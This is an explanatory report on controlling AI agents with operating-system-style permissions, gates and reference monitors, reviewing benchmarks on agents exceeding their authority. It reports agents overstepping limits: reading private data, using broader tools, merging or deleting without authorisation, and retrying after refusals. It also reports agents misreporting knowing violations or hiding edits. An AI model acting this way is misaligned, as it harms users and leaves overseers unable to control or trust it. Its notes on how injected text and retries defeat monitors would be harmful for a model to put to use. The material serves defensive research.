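# Controlling AI agents the way an operating system controls programs: permissions, sandboxes and overrides

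## The proposal and the operating-system ideas behind it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like read a file, run a command or send a request to a website. A surrounding program, the runtime, passes the user's request to the model, carries out any tool call in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task is finished. Because the model only produces text, it can change files or send messages only through the runtime.

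An operating system is the software that stands between the programs on a computer and the computer's memory, files and network connections. Since the 1960s part of its work has been protection: a program that asks for a file gets it only if a check finds a record that permits the request. The proposal is to hold agents in the same way. Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted program, however well its makers trained it, and would put a gate (an enforcement point outside the model that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect) in front of four things:

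- the tools the agent can call;
- the ways it can run code, such as a command shell or a script, since code can often do what a tool refuses to do;
- the outside systems it can reach, along with the passwords and keys that open them;
- overrides, meaning any mechanism that widens permissions, suspends a gate or halts the agent.

Several groups developed versions of this idea in 2025 and 2026. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a growing line of work that treats the model as an untrusted or at best probabilistic component and relies on isolation and checks around it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, give the most literal mapping, a table in which the model corresponds to the untrusted user of a computer, the runtime to the kernel (the operating system's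 privileged core), and tools to system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). But Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, argue that the whole agent has become an operating system, with the model as its processor, because the agent shares a machine's files, processes and connections among several activities. Both of these 2026 papers conclude that the check has to be in the code that turns model output into effects.

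Existing products are a long way from this. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agent products. They found 11 intact. Another 26 were weakened, because the protection depends on the model behaving well or on a check that can be bypassed, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. These numbers rest partly on judgement, since the researchers based most verdicts on documentation, source code and the literature. When they tested 25 of the mechanisms by experiment, two verdicts changed. They offer the plausible explanation that agent builders treated the model as a cooperative part of their own system, whereas operating-system designers assumed that a running program might be hostile.

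### One failing test

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent to repair one failing test in one repository (a store of source code and its history) and to open a pull request, a request for the maintainers to add the change to the main code. The agent may read the code, edit it on its own branch and run the tests. It may not merge the change, deploy the software, read secrets or edit the rules that govern it.

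Autonomy escalation occurs when an agent, in the course of its work, does more than its principal, the person or program it acts for, authorised. For example, an agent might merge its own pull request without authorisation because the tests pass and the job looks finished. The term covers cases where an agent misreads its task, deliberately tries to escape control, or is steered by prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that acts on it like an instruction from its principal. Escalation does not require a software flaw. If the agent runs under the developer's account, and that account can merge, the merge goes through like any other.

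Ability, permission and authority are different things. An ability is something a model can do, whether or not it is allowed to. Abilities come with the model and grow when someone trains a better one. A permission is a recorded right of one party to perform one kind of operation on one resource. Authority is everything an agent can cause to happen through its permissions and connections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, makes a similar distinction, noting that a highly able system need not have much autonomy and that permissions can let it inspect records without changing them. It adds that the boundaries have to cover indirect channels, because people and other software can turn a system's outputs into actions.

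That last point explains why authority usually exceeds the recorded permissions. The repair agent has permission to write to one branch. But if a build server holds the deployment keys and automatically runs whatever arrives on any branch, the agent also has the authority to deploy, even though no record grants it. Gates are meant to reduce authority to what the task needs, and they don't change the agent's ability.

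### Two modes and a matrix

The oldest form of the idea is in the processor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) starts with a register that holds the lowest memory address the running program may use and how far its memory extends beyond that address. The hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers. A program that could change the numbers could get around the check, so the processor accepts new ones only while a privileged state bit is on. The kernel runs with the bit on, in kernel mode, and other programs run with it off, in user mode. To make a request of the kernel, a user program uses an instruction that turns the bit on and simultaneously transfers control to the kernel at a planned entry point, and the program has no other way to turn the bit on.

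Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gives examples of what user mode forbids: input and output instructions, changes to the memory protection registers, and halting the machine. User programs also cannot change which addresses they are permitted to use, because the kernel keeps that table in memory they cannot reach. A gate over an agent must likewise be out of the agent's reach, which is why overrides belong on the list of four. "Ring 0" is another name for kernel mode, and the title *Ring-0 by Default* refers to the complaint that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the user whose machine it is on, whether the output follows the user's request or a sentence on a web page.

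Two modes are too coarse for the repair task, where the agent should be able to do some things to the repository and others not at all. Lampson's access matrix is the finer instrument. Each row is a domain, a party with its own set of powers, and each column is an object that needs protection. The cell A[d, x] holds the set of access attributes that domain d has for object x. A request by d to perform operation r on x passes exactly when r is in A[d, x]. For the invented task, a matrix with three rows and three columns could look like this:

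| | Repository | Secrets store | Policy file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | read, write to own branch, open pull request | none | none |
| Maintainer | owner, read, write, merge | read | owner, read, write |
| Deployment service | read | read | none |

When the agent asks to merge, the check looks in the first cell, finds no "merge" and refuses.

Lampson also gives rules for changing the matrix over time. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add attributes for that object to any row. A domain with "control" over another domain can remove attributes from that domain's row. A domain that holds an attribute without owning the object can pass it on only if the attribute carries a mark called the copy flag. This restriction helps prevent a half-tested subordinate program from giving access away. The repair agent's row contains no ownership, control or copy flags, so under these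 rules the agent cannot change the matrix.

Other parties can change cells, though, which makes it hard to tell from the table who has what authority. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of asking whether there is any way an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X. An auditor has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on. The same audit of an agent would have to follow every program and person that acts on the agent's output, and there are formal limits on how far such an analysis can go.

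### Access lists and capability tokens

Nearly every cell of the matrix is empty on a real system, so nobody stores it whole. It can be stored by columns, giving each object an access control list of the parties that may use it and what each may do. It can also be stored by rows, so that each domain holds its own entries, one per object. Each of these entries is a capability token, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. (In operating-system texts the term is just "capability", a word that AI researchers use for what a model can do.) The idea dates from mid-1960s work at MIT on machines that ran many users' computations at once. In that design, a program referred to an entry in its list by number, and could reach a segment of memory only through an entry whose indicators allowed reading, writing or execution.

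Access lists and tokens hold the same information, but with a list the system checks who is making the request, while with a token it checks only whether the token is valid. If an agent runs under the developer's account, an access list can't be used to distinguish the two, so the agent gets all of the developer's access. If the agent instead holds a single token for one branch of one repository, it has no way even to refer to the secrets store.

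Tokens make it harder to find out who can reach the secrets store, because an administrator has to find every copy of a token instead of reading a single access list. Taking a right back is harder for the same reason. Lampson observed that a single system normally contains several unrelated protection mechanisms, and systems that run agents are likely to as well.

Both forms leave open who may change the records. Saltzer and Schroeder call control discretionary when the creator of an object may change the controls on it. Under mandatory control, which they call "nondiscretionary", a central policy binds the creator too. A policy here means the written rules for who may take which actions and under what conditions. An agent constantly creates files, branches and background jobs, and sometimes further agents. If control were purely discretionary, the agent would set the access rules for all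 of them. The rules that confine an agent therefore have to be mandatory for the agent, even where the maintainer is free to change them.

### The reference monitor

A matrix is only a record, so a component called the reference monitor has to consult it on every request. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the standard requirements for a reference monitor. Every access must go through it, no program under its control can tamper with it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it works. The third requirement concerns the trusted computing base, which is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. All of the monitor's code is part of that base, and no one can check a base of millions of lines.

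Li and colleagues find that the most common safeguard in agent products, a rule in the prompt such as "do not merge", meets none of these three requirements. The rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as the web pages and files it should guard against, so text in those pages and files can override it, however carefully the rule is worded. A second model that judges the first one's actions is better placed, but it still reads text that the agent wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a monitor may correctly refuse 99 per cent of forbidden requests, a good result in most of machine learning, and still be vulnerable to an attacker who can try many variations to find the other 1 per cent.

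*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) restates the old requirements for agents. The control runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot write to the control's code, configuration or stored state. The control sits on the only path between the agent and any consequential action, so the agent cannot skip it. It also fails closed, meaning that actions are refused if the check is missing, broken or unreachable. The agent does not start without the control, and stops taking consequential actions if the control disappears midway.

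The second of these conditions is hard to meet. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor placed around an agent whose internals nobody can inspect, points out that many defences cover only the agent's declared interface, such as its list of tools. These defences assume that no other path exists, but whether that is true depends on how someone set up the machine.

### Eight principles from 1975

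Saltzer and Schroeder also gave eight design principles, and most of the later argument about agents draws on them. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. For the repair agent, that is access to one branch of one repository. Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also means that designers should distrust any scheme that reuses an old decision, because the permission behind it may have changed. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. Their reason is that an agent missing a permission gets stuck and a person notices, while an action that someone forgot to forbid succeeds and may go unnoticed for months.

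Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because normal use does not exercise improper access paths and only close inspection will find them. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single deception is enough. For example, whoever writes a change cannot also approve it. Open design means that security does not depend on attackers being ignorant of the mechanism. Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because it can carry information between them. Psychological acceptability means designing controls that people will routinely apply correctly, which matters for any scheme in which a person approves an agent's actions one by one.

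Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for the proposal, because a reference monitor depends most on the latter two. Many general-purpose systems of Saltzer and Schroeder's day had been tested, and in every case users had built programs that obtained unauthorised access. No method existed that would exclude flaws altogether, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warning signs for designers.

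### Motives and options

"Boxing" is the precursor to these controls in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It meant keeping a powerful AI on an isolated machine and communicating with it through a narrow channel. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classed boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do, and contrasted this with motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at.

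A more recent version of the contrast separates motivation control from option control. Motivation control is the attempt to shape an AI's motives, while option control is the attempt to shape the set of actions open to it. An agent's options depend on both its abilities and its surroundings, so a developer can restrict them by building a less able model or by changing the environment, as the gates do. If no available action could lead to a given catastrophe, the agent's motives would not matter for preventing it, though they would still affect whether the agent did useful work.

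Many people in the field have been pessimistic about option control because a system much more able than its overseers may find routes they never thought to close, or act in ways they cannot recognise as harmful until too late. This objection is strongest against relying on human-built gates to contain a superintelligence. It is weaker for agents whose plans people and ordinary software can still follow, and is not enough reason to reject option control for them.

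The proposal also differs from boxing in that it aims to control a connected agent rather than isolate it. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish systems that isolate their users from systems with controlled sharing, where each item has its own rules about who may do what. They warn that controlled sharing needs much more complicated machinery. A coding agent is useful because it is connected, and *Kairos* notes that such agents routinely receive a repository, a shell and network access. The gates therefore have to let most actions through and stop a few, which is harder to engineer than isolation.

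Gates are only part of a theory of alignment. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) sorts methods of controlling AI into a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom to government and society at the top. Sandboxes (environments that limit code's access to files, network and machine resources) and resource quotas sit near the bottom, with the system software. Training, reward and harm prevention are higher up.

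### Where the analogy helps and where it strains

The gate's main attraction is that it works without any information about why the agent acts. Lampson wrote that the first protection mechanisms existed to keep "one user's malice or error" from harming other users, and that designers later saw the same reasons apply to programs. The gate receives the same request whether a merge comes from a confused model, an injected instruction or a hidden aim, and the same missing entry in the matrix stops it. The alternatives are statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a model trained never to do something will avoid it with some probability, which varies with the input and the context.

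The strain comes from assuming, as operating-system designers mostly could, that a program has fixed code, which an analyst can read before it runs, and a developer who declares what it needs. On Android, the developer picks from a set of permissions, and the user sees the list. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such developer or fixed app. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and in effect writes many small programs to carry it out, and the next instruction may call for different permissions. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes restoring the missing declaration by requiring an agent to submit a manifest of its task before it starts. The system then creates only the permissions that the manifest justifies. Someone or something still has to get the manifest right, which is as difficult as writing the policy was.

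Even one short task can need different permissions at different moments. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining the code that agents run, gives the example of installing software packages and then running a test. The installation needs access to the network and permission to write files to a particular folder, but the test should not keep either permission.

It is also hard to separate an agent's decisions from its actions. An agent that works a web browser may produce only mouse clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is very different from a rule about merging code. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that agents are supposed to take some instructions from what they read, such as the documentation they need to use a tool. They compare this with programs that load new code while running. Browsers confine such code according to where it came from, but an agent usually has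 no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

Even if all these problems were solved, access control would still have a limit. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, calls it "necessary but insufficient" because it can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but cannot ensure that they are correct. The repair agent, for example, could make the failing test pass by weakening it until it checks nothing. Because the agent has permission to edit its branch, run the tests and open the pull request, every gate would let the change through to the maintainer.

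## How often agents exceed their authority when nothing stops them

Gates take engineering work and slow agents down, so the case for them depends partly on how agents behave without them. In 2026, several groups gave agents more access than a task needed and counted how often the agents used the extra access. Models that could do the work overstepped in 10% to 60% of runs, and much of that spread probably comes from how the researchers built the tasks.

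### Three sources of escalation

The simplest reason an agent exceeds its authority is that extra access can help with the task. An agent repairing a failing test might read a colleague's private notes on the bug because nothing blocks it from doing so. Nobody is attacking the system, and the agent isn't looking for holes in the controls. To prevent this, a gate needs narrow permissions and has to cover ordinary actions, including reads. It also has to leave the agent a permitted way to finish the task or to ask, or the work stops.

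With prompt injection, an outsider picks the action and can rewrite the planted text until it works, so the agent's own view of whether the action is allowed is little use to a gate. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a detector on models' internal activations to pick out actions that the model itself treats as unauthorised. On a standard set of injection tests, the detector flagged only 7 to 9 per cent of the injected actions in two models, no more than its false-alarm rate on harmless ones. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they took the planted text for the user's own request. A gate against injection therefore has to ignore the agent's reasons and check the recorded permissions and, where possible, the source of the instruction.

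An agent may also deliberately take an action that its input shows is off limits, and may hide having done so. The gate then has to withstand repeated attempts, other routes to the same result and interference with the gate itself, and nobody can treat the agent's account of its actions as evidence. Anderson's requirement that no program under the monitor's control can tamper with the monitor matters most in this case.

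Agents that deliberately exceed their authority are often trying to be useful. In one experiment in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents worked on a pipeline that builds and releases software, and some exceeded the scope delegated to them. Their written reasoning cited the reward formula or their standing against other agents in 347 of 396 such violations, and 383 of the 396 happened where agents competed for reward. Those violations were deliberate, but the agents were simply trying to score well. A gate blocks the same request whatever the agent's motive, but its designer has to decide which sources of escalation it must withstand.

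### A benchmark of tempting shortcuts

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how agents widen their own access in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker or any outside instruction to do so. They call this "authorization drift". Their Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, including finance, security and office work. Each task can be completed by a permitted but laborious route, and also offers several forbidden shortcuts. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent already has the contact record it needs. A drifting agent also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

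The boundary covers the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may run. A run counts as drift if any tool call matches one listed as forbidden in the annotations. To judge success separately, the researchers delete the forbidden steps from the record and ask another model whether the run still completed the task.

They ran 13 models and evaluated 25,207 trajectories, each the full record of one run. The six models that completed at least 90 per cent of tasks drifted in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed the task in 92.3 per cent of runs and drifted in 57.1 per cent. In 39.9 per cent it completed the task without drifting. The other cells below follow by subtraction, as percentages of all runs:

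| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No drift | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 39.9 | 52.4 | 92.3 |
| Task not completed | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Total | 42.9 | 57.1 | 100 |

The model succeeded in 92.3 per cent of these runs but overstepped its authority in more than half of those successes, which a test of task success alone would miss. It does not seem to have needed the shortcuts, because its success rate was about the same in the runs without drift, at 92.8 per cent. Across eight of the models, 86.18 per cent of the tasks analysed had at least one successful run without drift.

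Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift. Sonnet 4.6 crossed the data boundary in 45 per cent of runs and each of the other three boundaries in 13 to 15 per cent. Excess reading also tended to happen early, while agents expanded the task or tried to use forbidden tools later. A gate that checks only actions that change something would therefore miss most of the drift counted in this benchmark. Rerunning the task would not help much either, because for the three models that drifted in more than half of runs, a task that produced drift once produced it in roughly 83 to 86 per cent of attempts.

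Cao and colleagues report that more capable models drift more. This holds across the whole table, but mainly because weak models often fail to act at all. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3 per cent of runs and completed only 27 per cent. Among the six strongest models, drift does not rise steadily with size, and the largest of them drifted least. Lower drift also came with less success when the researchers changed the program around one Qwen model. Making the model plan before executing cut drift from 61 to 8 per cent, but success among the drift-free runs fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

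The benchmark is a stress test, as its makers say, and its rates do not estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts, and most tasks contain exactly six such shortcuts. One of the two models used for the trial runs later had the highest drift rate of all 13, a result this selection would tend to produce. The results of permitted tool calls also contain remarks that make a forbidden next step look natural. The researchers distinguish these remarks from prompt injection because they give no instruction, but the difference is small.

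Some of the drift may have been unavoidable. A human auditor checked 20 tasks and found the permitted path feasible in 70 per cent of them. With so few tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85 per cent. The successful drift-free runs are better evidence that most tasks could be completed within the permitted limits, but about one task in seven had no such run.

### Tasks built from reported cases

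In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the specific actions that were out of bounds. In one, the user lets the agent read a forum to diagnose a programming error but not post there, and the agent publishes a reply containing the user's code. The researchers then expanded the cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

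The test environment does not block the forbidden action, and a simulated user is available to answer questions. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three runtimes, produced 6,864 trajectories. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of them, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and runtime. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

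The researchers compared ordinary pressure with attack using 87 pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped their authority in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6 per cent under malicious injection, and the rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models. Gates that screen only for hostile text would therefore miss many violations. The comparison does not show that injection is less dangerous, though, because the injected text was fixed in advance and a real attacker could keep revising it.

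Agents took the forbidden action at similar rates whether or not it did direct harm. The rate was 17.9 per cent when it did and 20.8 per cent when it did not, a difference that could be chance. Models that have learned to avoid harm may have learned much less about staying in scope. Some of the models in *Permitted but Unauthorized* refused to exceed their authority even though doing so would have been advantageous, but they mostly gave harm or fairness as the reason and mentioned ownership or scope in only about 28 per cent of refusals. An access check has an advantage here because it does not need to judge whether an action is harmful.

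Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for the rest, but asking may not be the reason. Although the researchers adjusted for model, runtime, reasoning effort and domain, some tasks may make the boundary more obvious, leading agents both to ask and to stay within it. Asking plausibly helps too, since the simulated user refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. Real people, whose approval is also a control, are less consistent.

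The drift rates of the strongest models in the Authorization Drift Benchmark are two to three times as high as the overall rate in AuthorizationBench, and there are several reasons to expect that. Cao and colleagues selected tasks that a model had already failed, while Zhang and colleagues did not require any model to fail. A typical drift task offers six ways to overstep, whereas AuthorizationBench counts only the actions named for each case. The drift benchmark also counts a lot of unnecessary reading as overstepping. Since the two studies have no models in common, their results cannot show how much each difference contributes.

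AuthorizationBench does not measure prevalence either, because all its tasks derive from cases in which an agent had overstepped. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one, but this may hold only for tasks like theirs. Still, agents often overstepped with no attacker present on two sets of tasks built in quite different ways. That is enough to justify narrow permissions, even without a good estimate for everyday use.

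### Choosing the more powerful tool

An agent can also overstep by picking a broader tool than the job requires. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. Many agents work through "skills", written modules that describe a kind of task, its limits and the tools it usually needs. In the first part of the benchmark, a model chooses a skill from a library of 20. In the second, it is given a skill and chooses which tools to use. Skills and tools have five levels of power, and the broader options are convenient because they often need fewer details from the agent.

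When choosing a skill, the models failed on 35.5 to 52.7 per cent of 600 requests, nearly always because they picked one with more power than the request needed. When choosing tools, they went beyond the minimum set on 43.8 to 61.2 per cent of 1,543 requests. The failure rate reached 92 per cent in settings where a broader option looked faster or simpler.

These figures probably overstate the danger. The models could not see the power levels, and the prompt for choosing a skill did not ask for the least powerful one. For tools, any choice outside the minimum set counts as excess, even if the additional tool is no more powerful than the others. The models also only named tools, without running them. Still, the results show that ordinary documentation is a poor substitute for least privilege. If a runtime offers an agent every tool and relies on the descriptions to steer it towards the narrow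 ones, the agent will often choose broader ones.

ToolPrivBench isolates this choice with 544 scenarios in which either a weaker or a stronger tool is enough for the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes the benchmark as measuring whether an agent takes the stronger tool at once or switches to it after the weaker one fails temporarily. The second pattern matters for gates because an agent can mistake an unexplained refusal for another temporary failure.

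Training can reduce the problem. Tu and Tu trained a small model with a penalty for using more authority than a task needed, and the share of test runs with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. That was the best of three training runs, and the other two did clearly worse on a shorter check. They conclude that learned restraint can supplement gates and sandboxes but does not replace them.

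### Crossing a known limit

Most of these tasks leave it unclear whether the model noticed the limit. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of tasks that differ only in one fact, such as a line of policy, that determines whether an action is authorised. The mock tools do not block unauthorised actions. After reading that the action was not allowed, four open models (whose weights anyone can download) took it in 2, 3, 5 and 13 per cent of episodes. These tasks differ too much from the others for a direct comparison, but the lower rates suggest that much overreach occurs because limits are implied or overlooked.

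Agents sometimes misreported their knowing violations. Some acted first and then asked for permission as though the action were still pending. In a set of 1,081 knowing violations, the final report was false in 70 per cent of the cases with such a late request and in 8 per cent of the others. A person who saw only the request would have thought the agent was careful. If a gate requests approval itself before the action runs, the person knows that the action is still pending.

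Developers describe similar behaviour in newer models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned release. Fayyazi and colleagues quote OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". They also cite earlier accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that ran a destructive clean-up on machines the user had not named, or hid unauthorised edits from the change history. These accounts give little indication of how often this happens, but they show that a leading developer treated failure to stay within scope as a reason to withhold a model, which counts against relying on training alone.

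### What an explicit refusal changes

Agents behave quite differently when they see an explicit notice that an action is not allowed. Fayyazi and colleagues ran three small open models on 20 airline customer-service tasks, with a policy on which bookings an agent may change or cancel. In one version, whenever the agent opened a booking, it saw whether the policy allowed these actions. In the 95 cases where agents saw a refusal, they acted against it once (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 5.7 per cent). One model, gpt-oss, still broke the policy in about a third of episodes. Two thirds of its wrongful cancellations involved bookings it had never opened.

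A second experiment gives better evidence because it compares the same decisions with and without a refusal. The researchers placed the three models at 99 points where another agent had gone on to break the policy. The models continued the violation in 40, 15 and 6 per cent of cases. When the record also included a question about that exact action and a reply that it was not allowed, two of the models never continued, and the third did so once.

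*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found compatible results in commercial models. Three models applied written rules almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy between 97.3 and 100 per cent. But all ten models in the study stopped to ask the user about ambiguous limits less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 per cent when judging to 4.2 per cent when doing the task.

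A gate should therefore report its decisions to the agent. If many agents overstep because they never learn where the limit is, a clear refusal at the moment of the attempt shows them, even if they never thought to check. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building runtimes, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends that the message name the person or rule that blocked the action and state that the action did not take place.

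However, the announcement cannot replace the block. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* leaves open whether models retry a refused action in another form, but some appear to. In one of Fayyazi and colleagues' transcripts, an agent was refused permission to change a locked file but made the change anyway, because the control was wrongly assumed to cover the only route to the file. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests and watching the agent carry on with another approach, with no way to tell whether it still respected the intended limit. The agent may have taken each refusal to rule out one method, when the practitioner meant to rule out the whole goal.

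Agents also sometimes break rules written in their prompts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that agents took the unsafe action in 12.9 per cent of trials in scenarios with a rule against it, and in 81.0 per cent of trials in scenarios without one. The two groups of scenarios differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the rule. Most of the violations in scenarios with a rule came from a single scenario about deleting backups, where the rate was 46.1 per cent.

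Larger models may not respond to refusals as the small open ones did. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returned a refusal instead of results when it could not answer a question. Three models then mostly stopped guessing, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed, responding that they had no answer in 3.2 per cent of cases, up from 1.4 per cent. Declining to answer a question differs from respecting a permission, so this result is only a reason to test each model on the refusals its gate will send.

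Announcing the boundary helps mainly with agents that overstep for convenience. An attacker, or an agent working against its limits, can learn from a refusal where the boundary lies. Hiding the boundary would not solve this, because either could find it by trial and error. The permission check has to work even against someone who knows its rules, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design already required.

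## Deciding what an agent may do for a given task

A gate needs a policy to enforce, and for most agent tasks the only specification is a sentence or two from the user. An administrator, a model or the user can turn that into rules about particular operations on particular resources, or the user can decide on each action as it comes up. The agent cannot finish the work if the rules are too tight, while rules that are too loose allow actions the gate was meant to block.

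### One comment on one issue

Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent that operates a web browser and is asked to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where teams keep code and discuss problems in numbered issues. The request implies three rules. The agent may open issue 745, it may write in the comment box, and it may not use anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The last rule matters most because the browser is already logged in as the user.

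Very little of this is in the sentence. For example, "We're done" could suggest closing the issue, but a least-privilege policy must not allow that unless the user asks for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which a policy has to be specific: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments the tool may take, how much of its output goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent may inherit. If a rule allows the comment tool without restricting its arguments, the agent could comment on any issue.

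Suppose the user's next request is "summarize issue 745 for me". Spelled out for both requests, the policies might look like this:

| Operation | Comment that we're done | Summarise the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | allowed | allowed |
| Read the whole discussion | not needed | allowed |
| Write a comment | allowed once | refused |
| Open other issues that 745 depends on | refused | unclear |
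| Anything else | refused | refused |

Christodorescu and colleagues raise a case where the right permissions are unclear. An agent might find that issue 745 depends on another issue and summarise both, which the user may well want. But a planted comment could lead the agent to a confidential issue in the same way. Whether the agent should be allowed to read the other issue depends on where the suggestion came from and how far it widens the task.

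The agent's context, the text the model has received so far, also poses a problem. By the second request it includes the issue page, and anyone who can comment on the issue may have written part of the page. If a model predicts the new policy from the whole context, a planted sentence can influence the agent's permissions. Clearing the context first is secure, but the agent loses what it learned from earlier work. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this problem open. They suggest policy languages precise enough for a program to work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall permissions.

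The permission to comment should also end with the first request. *CreepScope* (2026) compares four lifetimes for permissions. An agent can have full access throughout, everything the task needs until the task ends, each permission from when it is first needed, or each permission for a single step. Under the third, permissions don't expire automatically, so the GitLab agent could still post comments while reading strangers' text for the summary. The single-step version is only an upper bound on what is achievable, because the experiment used an answer key to decide what each step needed.

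*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compared different ways of reusing earlier approvals while keeping the attacks and the agent's harmless history the same. In the four model families where reuse clearly mattered, attacks succeeded 11 to 35 per cent of the time when one approval covered all later uses of a tool. A system that derived a new policy from each task reduced this to below 1 per cent. Restricting an approval to the exact resource would not solve the GitLab case, because both requests concern issue 745 and the old approval would still match.

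Sometimes a request has no single least-privilege policy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one minimal policy for about 30 to 33 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft's online services, and for 3.2 per cent of tasks on Google's services. These alternatives always authorised different operations, so someone has to choose between them. Official rankings of permissions are little help, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11.

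### Rules an administrator fixes in advance

An administrator who writes one policy for every task can't know what the tasks will be, so the policy will be too loose for some and too tight for others. Companies have long accepted this problem with employees. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies assign permissions by job role because nobody could redo a person's permissions for every task. It argues that agents don't need this compromise, because their tasks arrive as text from which a program can compute permissions.

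The same problem affects OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to an account on another service. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out that OAuth gives an agent permission to use an operation such as "transfer", even though the user's task may imply only "transfer $100 to Bob". In their alternative, submitting the task authorises only the specific operations it implies.

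*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) compared fixed and task-specific policies on 20 email and file tasks. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. A fixed policy that blocked every change reduced this to zero, since every task required writing something. With a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks, but it still inappropriately followed an email that told it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With policies that a model wrote for each task, the agent completed 12.0 tasks, and the policies blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails.

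The comparison overstates the advantage of the generated policies, because a competent administrator would choose something between these two extremes. Fixed rules are also the natural way to set limits that apply to every task, such as a ban on reading the secrets store.

### Rules a model infers from the request

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a separate model writes the policy before the agent starts. This model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's address list, but not the contents of emails. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy, so an attacker's email cannot change the policy even if it misleads the agent.

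This isolation makes some policies less accurate. If the user asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy model cannot determine what to allow, because it is not allowed to read the email. A generated rule can also be wrong. In one published example, the user wants the agent to answer urgent work emails. According to the rule's explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block a reply to an urgent message titled "Server down". Conseca relies on experts to check that explanations and rules agree.

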